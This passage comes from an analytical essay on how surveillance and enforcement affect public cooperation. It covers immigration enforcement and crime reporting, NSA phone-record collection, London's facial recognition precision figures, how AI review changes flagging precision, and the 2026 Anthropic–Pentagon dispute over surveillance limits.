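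In an invented example, a is 20 percent, x is 10 and D is 20. The programme raises p from 10 to 50 percent for unauthorised immigrants, and reporting falls from 33 to 23 percent. An unauthorised offender's expected punishment rises from 0.79 to 0.92. A citizen cannot be deported, so his expected punishment falls with reporting, from 0.66 to 0.46. In this example, the programme does more to deter unauthorised immigrants from crime, but it lowers the risk for other offenders who target the immigrants' neighbours.

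Two findings support this account. The groups of counties where reporting fell furthest also had the largest increases in crime. And in police records from 75 cities, the Hispanic share of arrests fell after the programme began, as expected if non-Hispanic offenders were taking advantage of the drop in reporting. The second finding is less convincing on its own, because arrests also depend on reports. If Hispanic victims stop calling the police, fewer people will be arrested for crimes against them, and if many of those offenders are also Hispanic, the Hispanic share of arrests will fall even if the mix of people committing crimes stays the same. Gonçalves and colleagues also compared the drop in reporting with other possible causes, such as unemployment and wages, and found that it explained much more of the increase in crime.

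In Iraq, a civilian death caused by coalition forces reduced weekly tips in a typical province by about 3 percent. Secure Communities killed nobody, but Hispanic victims' reporting fell by ten times as much and stayed down. The studies differ in almost every respect, so the ratio means little. But the fall in reporting shows that an authority can lose a lot of information without using force if the people who have it think that talking will harm them.

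The loss had little to do with false positives in the usual sense. Unauthorised immigrants who avoided the police were afraid of being identified correctly, so a more accurate system would not have reassured them and might have frightened them more. Some citizens had reason to fear a mistake, since ICE unlawfully detained about 3,600 citizens through the programme between 2008 and 2011. But most of the US-born Latinos who said they would hesitate to call the police were probably worried about a relative or a neighbour.

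### Emergency calls during the raids of 2025

Immigration enforcement in 2025 was larger than Secure Communities and much more visible. ICE arrests more than quadrupled after January, according to Planet Money's *The economic chilling effect of Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026). Most arrests before then were transfers from jails and prisons, but agents began making many more in neighbourhoods, at workplaces and at immigration courts. Brookings reported nearly four times as many removals in the first year as in the peak year of Secure Communities.

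Calls to the police fell in several places. In Los Angeles, raids escalated in June 2025, and within two weeks calls were 28 percent below the previous year's level, or about 1,200 fewer a day. In July they were still down 5 percent. These figures come from a Los Angeles Times analysis reported in Que Onnda's *ICE raids in Los Angeles provoke fear* (2025). In Chicago, calls from Little Village, home to the city's largest Mexican American population, fell by more than 21 percent in the first two months of a federal operation, according to a review in Firehouse's *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a similar pattern in data from the interpreting service of Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, where calls fell most in June, July, November and December 2025, when ICE was most visible.

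None of these counts proves that fear kept victims from reporting crimes. The Denver Gazette's *After ICE raids surged this summer, calls to LAPD plummeted* (2025) noted that the fall in calls in Los Angeles coincided with large street protests downtown. In Little Village, crime had also fallen sharply, so residents had less to report. People who stay indoors also see fewer crimes and have fewer car accidents.

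Hospital records help with the first of these problems. A study of three Los Angeles emergency rooms, described in the Los Angeles Times' *ER visits from foreign-born patients fell drastically during ICE raids, study finds* (2026), found that visits by foreign-born patients fell by more than 20 percent in the four weeks after arrests escalated. Visits by US-born patients did not change. If protests and blocked roads had kept people at home, visits by both groups should have fallen. The foreign-born patients who still came were sicker, and the share of Mexican-born patients who needed a hospital bed rose by 4.8 percentage points, which suggests that people with milder problems were delaying care. In October, visits by immigrants were still 10 percent below their earlier level. People too frightened to see a doctor seem unlikely to call the police, although the comparison is imperfect because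 going to hospital requires a trip across the city.

Two older studies of Los Angeles reached different results. Muchow and Amuedo-Dorantes (2020) measured awareness of immigration enforcement by the number of related Google searches between 2014 and 2017. As searches rose, domestic violence calls fell in police districts where many Latino noncitizens lived. *Immigration Raids and 911 Calls in Hispanic Communities* (Huang 2019), an undergraduate paper, examined six raids in 2017 and 2018 that each detained more than 100 people. Calls from the city's Hispanic communities fell during the raids, but the drop disappeared once Huang accounted for the season, the day of the week and the previous level of calls. A raw comparison of a few weeks in 2025 with the same weeks in 2024 could mislead in the same way, though 28 percent is a large difference to attribute to ordinary variation.

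Calling the police has also led to detention in some cases. The Latin Times, summarising a report by The Marshall Project, describes Axel Sanchez Toledo, a father in Florida who called 911 to ask for a welfare check on his sick four-year-old daughter. Sheriff's deputies spoke to him about the request, worked out that he was undocumented and detained him for ICE. Residents who stayed silent under Secure Communities may have overestimated the danger of calling, but once a case like this becomes known, staying silent looks like a sensible response.

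### After George Floyd's murder

Researchers could settle many of these doubts if they knew how many incidents residents could have reported. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, used gunshots for this purpose. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, gunfire rose sharply in 13 large American cities while the number of 911 calls fell. Ang and colleagues propose the ratio of calls to shots as a measure of how people feel about the police.

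The two numbers moved in opposite directions, so a fall in crime is unlikely to explain the fall in calls. Police response times did not get much worse, so slow service does not seem to explain it either. The change also outlasted the protests. In national survey data, victims became less likely to report crimes because they feared police harassment.

Still, the murder took place in the first months of the pandemic, which changed daily life in every city at once and may also have affected calls. Calls fell in both white and non-white neighbourhoods, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people called less because they expected to be mistreated themselves. White residents may have called less out of anger, or because they feared what officers might do to the person they were calling about.

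Powell reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2026. Using the same national survey as Gonçalves and colleagues, he found that Americans had reported crimes at a constant rate for 30 years, through several periods of intense criticism of the police. But from the mid-2000s, people who did not report a crime were twice as likely as before to name the police as their main reason.

The national rate can stay steady even if one group's rate changes a lot. Hispanics were about an eighth of the US population in the 2000 census. If they alone became 30 percent less likely to report crimes, the national rate would fall only from about 34 to 33 percent, which would be easy to miss over three decades. Powell's result counts against the idea that scandals cause a lasting, general loss of cooperation, but it doesn't rule out a temporary loss, or a large one among people who have a particular reason to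 be afraid.

### Whether better targeting is enough

The evidence on crime favours narrower policing. Extra officers in dangerous places seem to reduce crime, and stops on weak suspicion add little or nothing. Petersen and colleagues compare stops with hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on small, high-crime areas, and problem-oriented policing, which tries to remove the causes of a recurring problem. They report that reviews of both alternatives draw on better studies and find larger reductions in crime, often without the same harm to individuals.

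Operation Impact suggests that an authority can lose the public's cooperation even when it concentrates on dangerous places. The department chose the zones by their crime rates and then encouraged new officers to stop people inside them, but a zone's high crime rate did not give officers good reasons to stop the particular people they found there.

Secure Communities is a more serious counterexample. It was about as well targeted as a mass check can be, since it checked only people the police had already arrested, yet it caused the largest measured drop in reporting in any of these studies. New York's mass stops were very poorly targeted, but reporting did not visibly change when they ended. If precision determined how much a measure reduced reporting, the stops should have had the larger effect.

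These findings make more sense if people decide whether to call the police based on what they think will happen to them when they do. A New Yorker who reported a burglary had little reason to think the call would lead to a frisk. An immigrant in Houston or Phoenix who reported one might have thought it would bring an officer who could ask for his brother's immigration papers. If this explanation is right, cooperation depends less on how well authorities target their checks than on whether they use contact with people who report crimes as a chance to check them too. Targeting still matters because it spares innocent people and saves officers' time.

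The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody has used a victim survey to measure crime reporting in New York, as Gonçalves and colleagues did for Secure Communities. The explanation also doesn't easily account for how callers in white neighbourhoods responded to the killing of George Floyd, unless they were thinking about other people's safety.

### Building cooperation by design

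If people withhold information because they distrust the police, the police could try to earn their trust. The best-known method is community policing, in which officers patrol on foot, hold meetings with residents and work on the problems that residents raise. *Community Policing Does Not Build Citizen Trust in Police or Reduce Crime* (2021) tested it in the Global South, where police often unjustly harm the citizens they are supposed to protect, and found that it improved neither trust nor crime. Community policing might not fail in countries with better-funded and less abusive police, but the finding is evidence against expecting friendly contact to produce cooperation wherever an authority wants it.

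Policies that make it less risky to come forward have a somewhat better record. *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting* (Jácome, 2022) studied a later policy called PEP, under which ICE concentrated on people who posed a threat to public safety. Immigrants who had committed no crime became less likely to be detained, which made it safer for them to report crimes, while those convicted of serious crimes were as likely to be detained as before. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, Jácome found that crime reporting by Hispanics rose by 4 percent, and Comino and colleagues found a rise of 9 percent after another reform that was friendlier to immigrants.

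Both gains are much smaller than the 30 percent fall under Secure Communities. The gap may partly reflect the different places and periods the studies cover. Fear may also spread faster than news of a safeguard, or immigrants may have heard about the policy change but not believed it would last.

They would have had some reason for doubt. The United States offers U visas to victims of serious crimes who help the police, but it issues only 10,000 a year. In 2023, more than 325,000 were waiting, with expected delays of five to ten years. Victims of property crime, which made up most of the additional crimes under Secure Communities, do not qualify.

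Local police cannot guarantee that immigrants who report crimes will be safe from deportation. William Bratton, who had ordered a high volume of stops as New York's police commissioner in the 1990s, was chief of police in Los Angeles by 2009. He wrote that year that a person reporting a crime "should never fear being deported", and that his department was losing effectiveness every day because immigrants were afraid to have any contact with it. He could tell his own officers not to ask about immigration status, but he had no authority over federal agents, who could detain a witness regardless of what the Los Angeles police had said.

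## What deployed systems have counted

Operating records have a gap similar to the one in crime statistics. A police force usually knows how many people it scanned, flagged, stopped and arrested. Officers follow up the flags and find out which were wrong, so the force can use these numbers to calculate a search's precision, but it can't calculate sensitivity because nobody tells it about the hostile people who passed unflagged. The records also don't show how many people gave up an attack because they expected a search, or how many residents stopped phoning in tips.

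Police can sometimes test a system's sensitivity. For facial recognition, they can add volunteers to the watchlist, have them walk past the camera, and count how many it flags. An agency looking for unknown terrorists has no comparable test, since it doesn't know what they have in common.

A secret programme can't deter anyone, so a lack of results counts more against it than against a search the public knows about.

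### Phone records

For years, the US National Security Agency secretly collected domestic phone records in bulk. A special court allowed it to collect records of most Americans' calls under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, and renewed the order about every 90 days. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when The Guardian published documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had leaked.

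To search the records, an analyst started from a phone number that an official had approved as suspicious. The analyst could look up every number that had been in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts in turn. Analysts call each step a hop. If every phone had been in contact with 100 others, one starting number would lead to 100 at the first hop, up to 10,000 at the second and up to a million at the third.

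The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) is an unusually well-informed audit. The board, an independent federal agency with members from both main parties, received classified briefings, read secret court opinions and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. It also let the intelligence agencies check the facts in its analysis of the programme's effectiveness.

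The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of none in which the programme had directly helped uncover an unknown plot. It recommended ending the programme. Two of the five members disagreed with the report's conclusions, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*.

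A "concrete difference" is a demanding standard, because a search can be useful without changing how a case ends. If it shows that a foreign suspect has no contacts in the United States, for example, investigators can drop a line of inquiry. But the programme had run under court orders since 2006, and terrorists who had never heard of the database could hardly have been avoiding it. Some may have distrusted phones anyway, which would be another reason not to expect much from the records.

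A narrower programme followed under the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The government needed a court order based on reasonable suspicion that a specific search term, such as a phone number, was associated with international terrorism. It could collect records only out to the second hop, meaning the records of numbers in direct contact with the original one. This was targeted monitoring in the usual legal sense, yet 14 orders in 2018 produced 434 million records, including duplicates, on more than 19 million phone numbers. The figures come from a separate statement published with a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

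That is about 1.4 million phone numbers per order, far more than the 10,000 in the example above. One likely reason is that many suspects had called a business or helpline that thousands of other people also call. The statement assumes that most of the numbers belonged to second-hop contacts, people who had been in touch with one of the suspect's contacts.

Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, wrote that the NSA programme led to only one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Fifteen intelligence reports drew on the records, and just two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of these, agents vetted a person and took no further action. The NSA received over 1.1 billion records between 2016 and 2018. Its analysts used about 22,000 search terms linked to Americans in 2016 and 165,000 in 2018, although some of those terms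 were not phone numbers and could not have matched a call.

Board members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze argued that following contacts over several hops can still add a lot to an investigation. The separate statement says this kind of analysis may become more important as encryption hides the content of messages, but also that terrorist groups had been moving from phone calls to newer, more secure apps. On that view, the method may be sound but the phone data out of date. A single investigation could also justify a programme if it stopped a serious attack, so the low count doesn't prove that the effort was wasted. But the low count is not evidence that collecting and searching more records would have uncovered more plots.

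### Scanning every face for a few wanted people

London's police have a much better record with live facial recognition. Cameras on a van or lamppost film passersby, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or courts are looking for. If it finds a likely match, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. This is broad monitoring, since it covers everyone who walks by, but the police name the people on the watchlist beforehand, so an alert points to someone they already had a reason to look for.

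Live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time and produced ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. If each arrest followed a correct alert, precision (the share of alerts that were correct) was at least 962 out of 972, or about 99 percent. It may have been higher, because officers don't arrest everyone the system correctly recognises.

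The hypothetical test with a 1 percent false positive rate would have flagged 30,000 harmless people in a crowd of this size. Live facial recognition avoids this because identifying a particular person is easier than judging whether someone might be a terrorist, which is what the German police tried to do with students. The London cameras only check whether a passer-by is a particular person, and an officer can usually settle that by looking at him and asking his name.

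Precision here measures whether the police found the right person, not whether that person was guilty or dangerous. By October 2025 the force had used the technology to make over 1,400 arrests in total, and more than 1,000 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls. During a later pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaking court-imposed conditions.

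The results depend heavily on the place and the watchlist. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at some of London's busiest railway stations between February and July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* gives the outcome, shown here beside the Metropolitan Police's two sets of figures.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
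|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | 3.2 |
| Croydon pilot, Oct 2025–March 2026 | over 470,000 | no figure | 173 | 3.7 |
| Railway stations, Feb–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The station cameras scanned half a million faces and produced one false alert and no arrests. At the Metropolitan Police's rates, that many faces should produce one or two false alerts and about 160 arrests. The software seems to have raised false alerts about as rarely as in the rest of London, but it made no correct matches, so its precision was zero.

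Several things could explain this, and the records don't show which of them did. The watchlist may have been short, or full of people who seldom use those stations. The cameras may have missed some of them. Or wanted people may have seen the signs and avoided the cameras, since the force announces each deployment and offers other routes to anyone who doesn't want to be scanned. Fraser Sampson, a former British commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, points out that shops use the technology to keep offenders out, whereas success for the police means making arrests. By that measure, he thought the trial had not been very fruitful. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, and the force extended it to the Underground in August.

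A longer watchlist might not help. The software compares every passing face with every face on the list, so false alerts grow roughly in step with the list's length if the settings stay the same. If the Metropolitan Police had used a list ten times as long, and the added people rarely came to London, it would have had about 100 false alerts instead of ten, with hardly any more arrests, and precision would have fallen to about 91 percent. Ben Russell, who leads national police work on facial recognition, wants forces to share a watchlist of the most serious offenders. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, he says that police at a London match against a Manchester team should have Manchester's data. He would leave out people wanted in Devon and Cornwall, because he thinks including them would be disproportionate and unlikely to produce results.

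The Metropolitan Police also claims a wider benefit, saying that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 percent from the same months a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Without figures from a similar area that had no cameras, we can't know how much of that fall would have happened anyway.

### Objections to a system that rarely errs

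Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police told the BBC that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant (*'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*).

Whether the force's statement is right depends on who walked past the cameras. Suppose the system made mistakes equally often for everyone. If 30 percent of the passers-by were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 630 such years. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18. The statement is therefore plausible only if about half the passers-by were Black, or if the force used a different test. The software need not be at fault, though, because people are more likely to resemble others of the same ethnic background, so a watchlist with many Black faces would produce more false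 matches with Black passers-by.

The harm was small in absolute terms. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people, did not stop the other four, and arrested none of them. By contrast, New York's police at the height of their campaign stopped several hundred thousand people a year and found no wrongdoing by them.

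Most of the critics' objections would remain even if the system never made a mistake. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch describes the station cameras as a "digital police line-up" that people may have joined without realising it. Chris Jones of Statewatch, another campaign group, told LBC that he entirely opposed having the technology on the streets of a free democratic society. They object to the collection itself, as campaigners did with bulk phone records. British Transport Police say that they immediately delete images of people who match nobody on the list, which partly answers this objection if people believe them.

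Section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 had earlier let police in designated areas stop and search people whom they did not suspect of anything. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated the right to private life, partly because officers had so much freedom to choose whom to stop. With a camera, officers don't make that choice because everyone is compared with the same list, but commanders still choose where to put the cameras and whom to put on the list.

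In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over both choices. The Metropolitan Police has since won a legal challenge to its own use of the cameras. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said afterwards that the technology had produced just 12 false alerts in a year (a different period from the one with ten false alerts). Big Brother Watch had urged the force to stop using it until Parliament legislated. In November 2026 the government announced a law that would let police use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present, and a regulator with the power to stop forces that break the rules.

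None of these records shows whether the cameras make Londoners less willing to help the police. If people decide whether to report crimes based on what they expect to happen when they do, street cameras may matter less than how officers use the technology when they meet witnesses. The Metropolitan Police has begun a trial in which 100 officers can photograph someone with a phone and search custody records for the face. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that officers may do this only to someone under arrest or detention, or to someone they believe has committed an offence and suspect is hiding their identity. That rule should protect most victims and witnesses. If officers began to scan people who had called for help, those with unpaid fines or expired visas would have a reason not to call.

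### What happens between a flag and an arrest

In London, officers correct most of the software's rare mistakes by talking to the person it flagged. The system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers compared the two pictures and still stopped six of them, then cleared all six after a short conversation. In the other four cases, the officers may have noticed the mistake or may just have lost sight of the person. The conversation works as a second check because the person is present and the officer treats the match as unconfirmed.

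Police also use facial recognition after a crime, by comparing a picture of an unknown suspect with their stored photographs. This is riskier. If the suspect is not in the database, the closest match is somebody else. Detectives then have the name and photograph of a person who looks like the suspect but is not in front of them to question. If a witness picks the same face out of a line-up, that adds little, because the software chose it for its resemblance. Evidence of a different kind, such as where the person was at the time, would help.

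Outside reviewers have found more to criticise in this use than in the live cameras. Britain's data protection regulator audited the Metropolitan Police and made 18 recommendations about searches of stored photographs, three of them urgent, and 11 about live scanning, none urgent. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* adds that, according to the police inspectorate, forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well facial recognition works as an investigative tool. So Londoners have a count of false alerts for live scanning, which seldom leads to a wrongful arrest, but no comparable count for searches of stored photographs, which are more likely to lead to one.

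Other systems work without a list of wanted people. US Customs and Border Protection analyses drivers' travel patterns on a large scale and flags vehicles that seem suspicious, so that agents can stop and search them. This account comes from the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups with a strong interest in the matter. The filing cites an Associated Press investigation.

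A flag of this kind is a guess about the purpose of a journey. A nurse who works nights and a smuggler may drive the same road at the same hour. An agent who reviews the flag before the stop looks at the same journeys the software analyzed, so his agreement adds very little evidence. He can't compare two photographs, so the first real check comes when he pulls the driver over. Every false positive therefore means stopping a harmless driver.

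To calculate such a programme's precision, outsiders would need to know how many vehicles it flagged and in how many of them agents found something. The New York stops suggest that precision can be very low when officers act on weak signs, and revealing this required a form for every stop and a lawsuit.

The lack of an early check matters most where the first response to a flag is severe. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, police have used a platform that pools data on residents and flags some of them as suspicious. A flag could lead to months in a detention camp. In 2024 the Israeli army denied reports that it had used an AI system called Lavender to identify militants in Gaza as targets for bombing. Even if such systems were as precise as the London cameras, about one flag in a hundred would be wrong. Most of the mistakes in London came to light only when an officer spoke to the person.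 A camp might release someone detained by mistake, though only after the harm was done, and if a bombing killed the person, nobody could discover the mistake by talking to them.

### What cheap review changes

Until recently, an agency might store a billion phone records but look closely at only a few of the people in them, because it had too few staff to read more of the results. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI has removed this limit, and that it can process in moments data that would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months.

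Location data is easy to get. American agencies buy it from brokers, who gather it from ordinary phone apps. One product, Locate X, lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and trace where else any of them has been. The US military also bought data from a company whose sources included a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. The data often has no names attached, but if a phone is at one address every night and another every weekday, its owner is not hard to identify. A person could identify a few owners in an afternoon, and software can do the same for thousands of phones and add their owners' web browsing and social media posts.

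The Intelligence and Security Committee defended bulk collection on the grounds that analysts saw only a tiny fraction of the data. That defence is weaker if software reads all of it, judges whose life looks suspicious and writes a summary, because it then depends on the claim that reading by a machine doesn't intrude on privacy.

Cheap review doesn't change the low base rate, however, and it can lead an agency to make more mistakes. Suppose an agency ranks a million people by how suspicious their records look, and 100 of them are hostile. The top 1,000 include 50 of the hostile people, and the top 10,000 include 80. Its analysts have time to read 1,000 files. Of the people whose files they read, they report 90 percent of the hostile ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones to the police. Then the agency buys an AI system that is exactly as accurate as its analysts but can read 10,000 files.

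| | Analysts read 1,000 files | AI reads 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people in the files | 50 | 80 |
| Hostile people passed to the police | 45 | 72 |
| Harmless people passed to the police | 95 | 992 |
| Precision | 32% | 7% |

The agency finds 27 more hostile people, which may be worthwhile, but it also sends the police to 897 more harmless people, or 33 for every additional hostile person. Precision falls even though the AI reviewer is no worse than the human ones, because the extra 9,000 files belong to people who looked less suspicious, only 30 of whom are hostile. Previously, the cost of analysts' time kept the agency from reading that far down the list.

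Reviewing a file takes less work than it did, but acting on a flag does not. Officers have to visit 1,064 people instead of 140, and most of those people will have done nothing wrong. An agency could prevent this by demanding stronger evidence before it passes on a name. It could also use the AI system to review the original 1,000 files more carefully, for instance by looking for innocent explanations that a busy analyst would miss. If that halved the number of harmless people passed on and the agency still found as many hostile people, precision would rise from 32 to about 49 percent. Having software read a file is also less intrusive than sending a detective to question someone's colleagues. So AI could make surveillance more precise if the agency used it to review files more accurately instead of reviewing more of them.

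### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 lawsuit concerned who decides how far AI surveillance may reach. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

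The terms were only contractual, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company therefore had to take the Pentagon's word that it kept to the limits, much as outsiders had to trust the NSA's account of its own controls.

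In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also worried that Claude might mistakenly collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

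Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

The two sides partly disagreed about what mass surveillance is. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, replied in effect that much of it is legal. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless facts into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of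 people.

The record gives Amodei's point some support. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has acknowledged buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. Its analysts needed approval only from the agency's own officials to search the American part of the data. This is broad monitoring, whether or not a lawyer would call it mass surveillance, because the data cover people whom nobody suspects. A ban that applied only to illegal surveillance would not stop it.

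On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August a court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

A month later a court in Washington ruled the other way, upholding by two votes to one a second designation that the government had made under a law with a broader definition of risk. The judges held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. They also concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain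 Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settles how much purchased data about Americans an AI system may read. In January, Hegseth had instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. If a supplier accepts the clause, only the law and the Pentagon's own rules limit domestic surveillance, and these already allow the Pentagon to buy and search Americans' location data without a warrant.

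## Surveys, changed behaviour and long-run distrust

Researchers can also ask people whether monitoring or force has made them less willing to help an authority, but people who live among armed men may have good reason not to answer honestly.

### Asking questions in front of the neighbours

A survey team in Afghanistan faced this problem in early 2011, when it wanted to know whether villagers supported the Taliban or the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the foreign troops fighting the Taliban. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) reports the results. Lyall is the political scientist who studied the shelling in Chechnya.

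According to an earlier version by Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), interviewers spoke to 2,754 men in 204 villages, in five provinces populated mostly by Pashtuns, the ethnic group at the centre of the Taliban insurgency. On average, three other people listened to each interview. The survey company had negotiated access with village elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. A man who praised the foreign troops in front of these listeners might have put himself in danger. He might also have praised them insincerely, in the hope of getting aid.

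The interviewers therefore asked about support for each side indirectly, by asking each man what he thought of four proposals. One was to build new prisons and train more judges. A third of the men, chosen at random, heard only the proposals. Another third heard that foreign forces had made them, and the rest heard that the Taliban had. Both sides had backed all four proposals, so the questions were believable.

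In an invented example, men rate the prison plan 3.2 out of 5 on average when they hear no sponsor named, 3.6 when they hear it came from the Taliban and 2.9 when they hear it came from foreign forces. The Taliban's name raises the rating by 0.4 and the foreigners' name lowers it by 0.3, which shows how the group feels about each side. Nobody listening can tell how any one man feels, because a man who rejects the foreigners' plan may just dislike new prisons. Hiding individual views this way makes the estimates less precise, so the researchers needed a large sample and combined the answers to all four questions.

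Most men were willing to answer. On average, only 4.5 percent said they didn't know what they thought of a proposal. In one district, Now Zad, many refused to answer because ISAF was fighting the Taliban there.

The interviewers asked directly about harm because men in the pilot surveys had been eager to describe it. Harm included injuries and property damage. About 37 percent of the men said ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33 percent said the Taliban had.

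### Why the same harm had different effects

Men who reported harm by ISAF were much more supportive of the Taliban than other men, and much less supportive of ISAF. Men who reported harm by the Taliban were slightly less supportive of the Taliban, but no more supportive of ISAF. Only harm by ISAF, then, was associated with a transfer of support to the other side. The estimated difference between the two transfers is 0.42 standard deviations of respondents' views on reform, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.81, so the difference could be very small or very large.

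Lyall and colleagues explain this by intergroup bias. People tend to excuse harm by their own side as forced by circumstances and to treat harm by outsiders as proof of bad character. Interviewers asked how often each side took precautions to avoid hurting civilians, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always). The average answer was 1.92 for the Taliban and 0.56 for ISAF, although the Taliban killed an estimated 2,080 Afghan civilians in 2010 and ISAF killed 440. In tribes that had publicly sided with the Taliban, men the Taliban had harmed supported it more than other men did.

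The study can't prove that harm changed anyone's mind, because the researchers randomised the sponsor of each proposal but not the harm. A man who already hated ISAF may have been quicker to blame it. ISAF attributed 89 percent of incidents that killed or wounded civilians to the Taliban, whereas the men blamed the two sides about equally. Differences in what was counted explain part of this gap, since ISAF did not systematically record damage to property. Villagers may also have blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs because they believed its patrols had attracted the attacks.

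When the researchers replaced the men's own accounts with military records of attacks near each village, or with records of civilian casualties, they found no consistent relationship with support for either side. These records are too coarse to show what happened to a particular family, so harm may still have had an effect. But if existing loyalties shaped whom the men blamed, harming fewer people would have helped ISAF less than the survey seems to suggest.

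These results seem to conflict with the rise in tips to soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan after insurgents harmed civilians, but both could be true. A man may report a bomb-maker who endangers his children without thinking any better of the soldiers who take his call. If so, surveys of support are a poor guide to how many people will inform. They can still help predict violence, since Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) say that attitudes were an important predictor of later insurgent attacks.

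The survey also suggests that an authority can repair some of the damage. ISAF sometimes returned to people it had harmed and gave them a single payment, typically about $2,500. Men who had received such a visit were no more inclined towards the Taliban than men whom ISAF had never harmed. They were 0.91 standard deviations less inclined towards the Taliban than men who had been harmed but received no visit (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 1.40).

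But ISAF had visited only 16 percent of the men it had harmed, and it was less likely to return to villages where it expected armed resistance, so it may have paid mostly people who were ready to forgive it. The Taliban had approached more than 60 percent of the men who said it had harmed them, often with a funeral speech, a modest monthly payment, or food and kerosene.

### Fairness and cooperation among Muslim New Yorkers

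In peacetime, researchers can ask people more directly whether they would help the police. For *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010) interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in New York by telephone between March and June 2009. They asked about helping the police in general and about reporting signs of terrorism.

Tyler and his co-authors compared two explanations of why people cooperate. The first is that people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of helping. They help if they think terrorism is a serious threat, if they think the police are good at stopping it, or if they expect harsher policing unless they help. The second is that people help an authority they regard as legitimate, meaning entitled to make decisions and have others follow them. The researchers expected legitimacy to depend on procedural justice, which in this research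 means that police listen before they decide, apply rules neutrally, explain what they do and treat people with respect.

The answers fit the second explanation better. People who thought the police acted fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate and more willing to cooperate. The perceived seriousness of the threat and the effectiveness of the police made little difference, and religiosity, cultural background and politics had weak effects at best.

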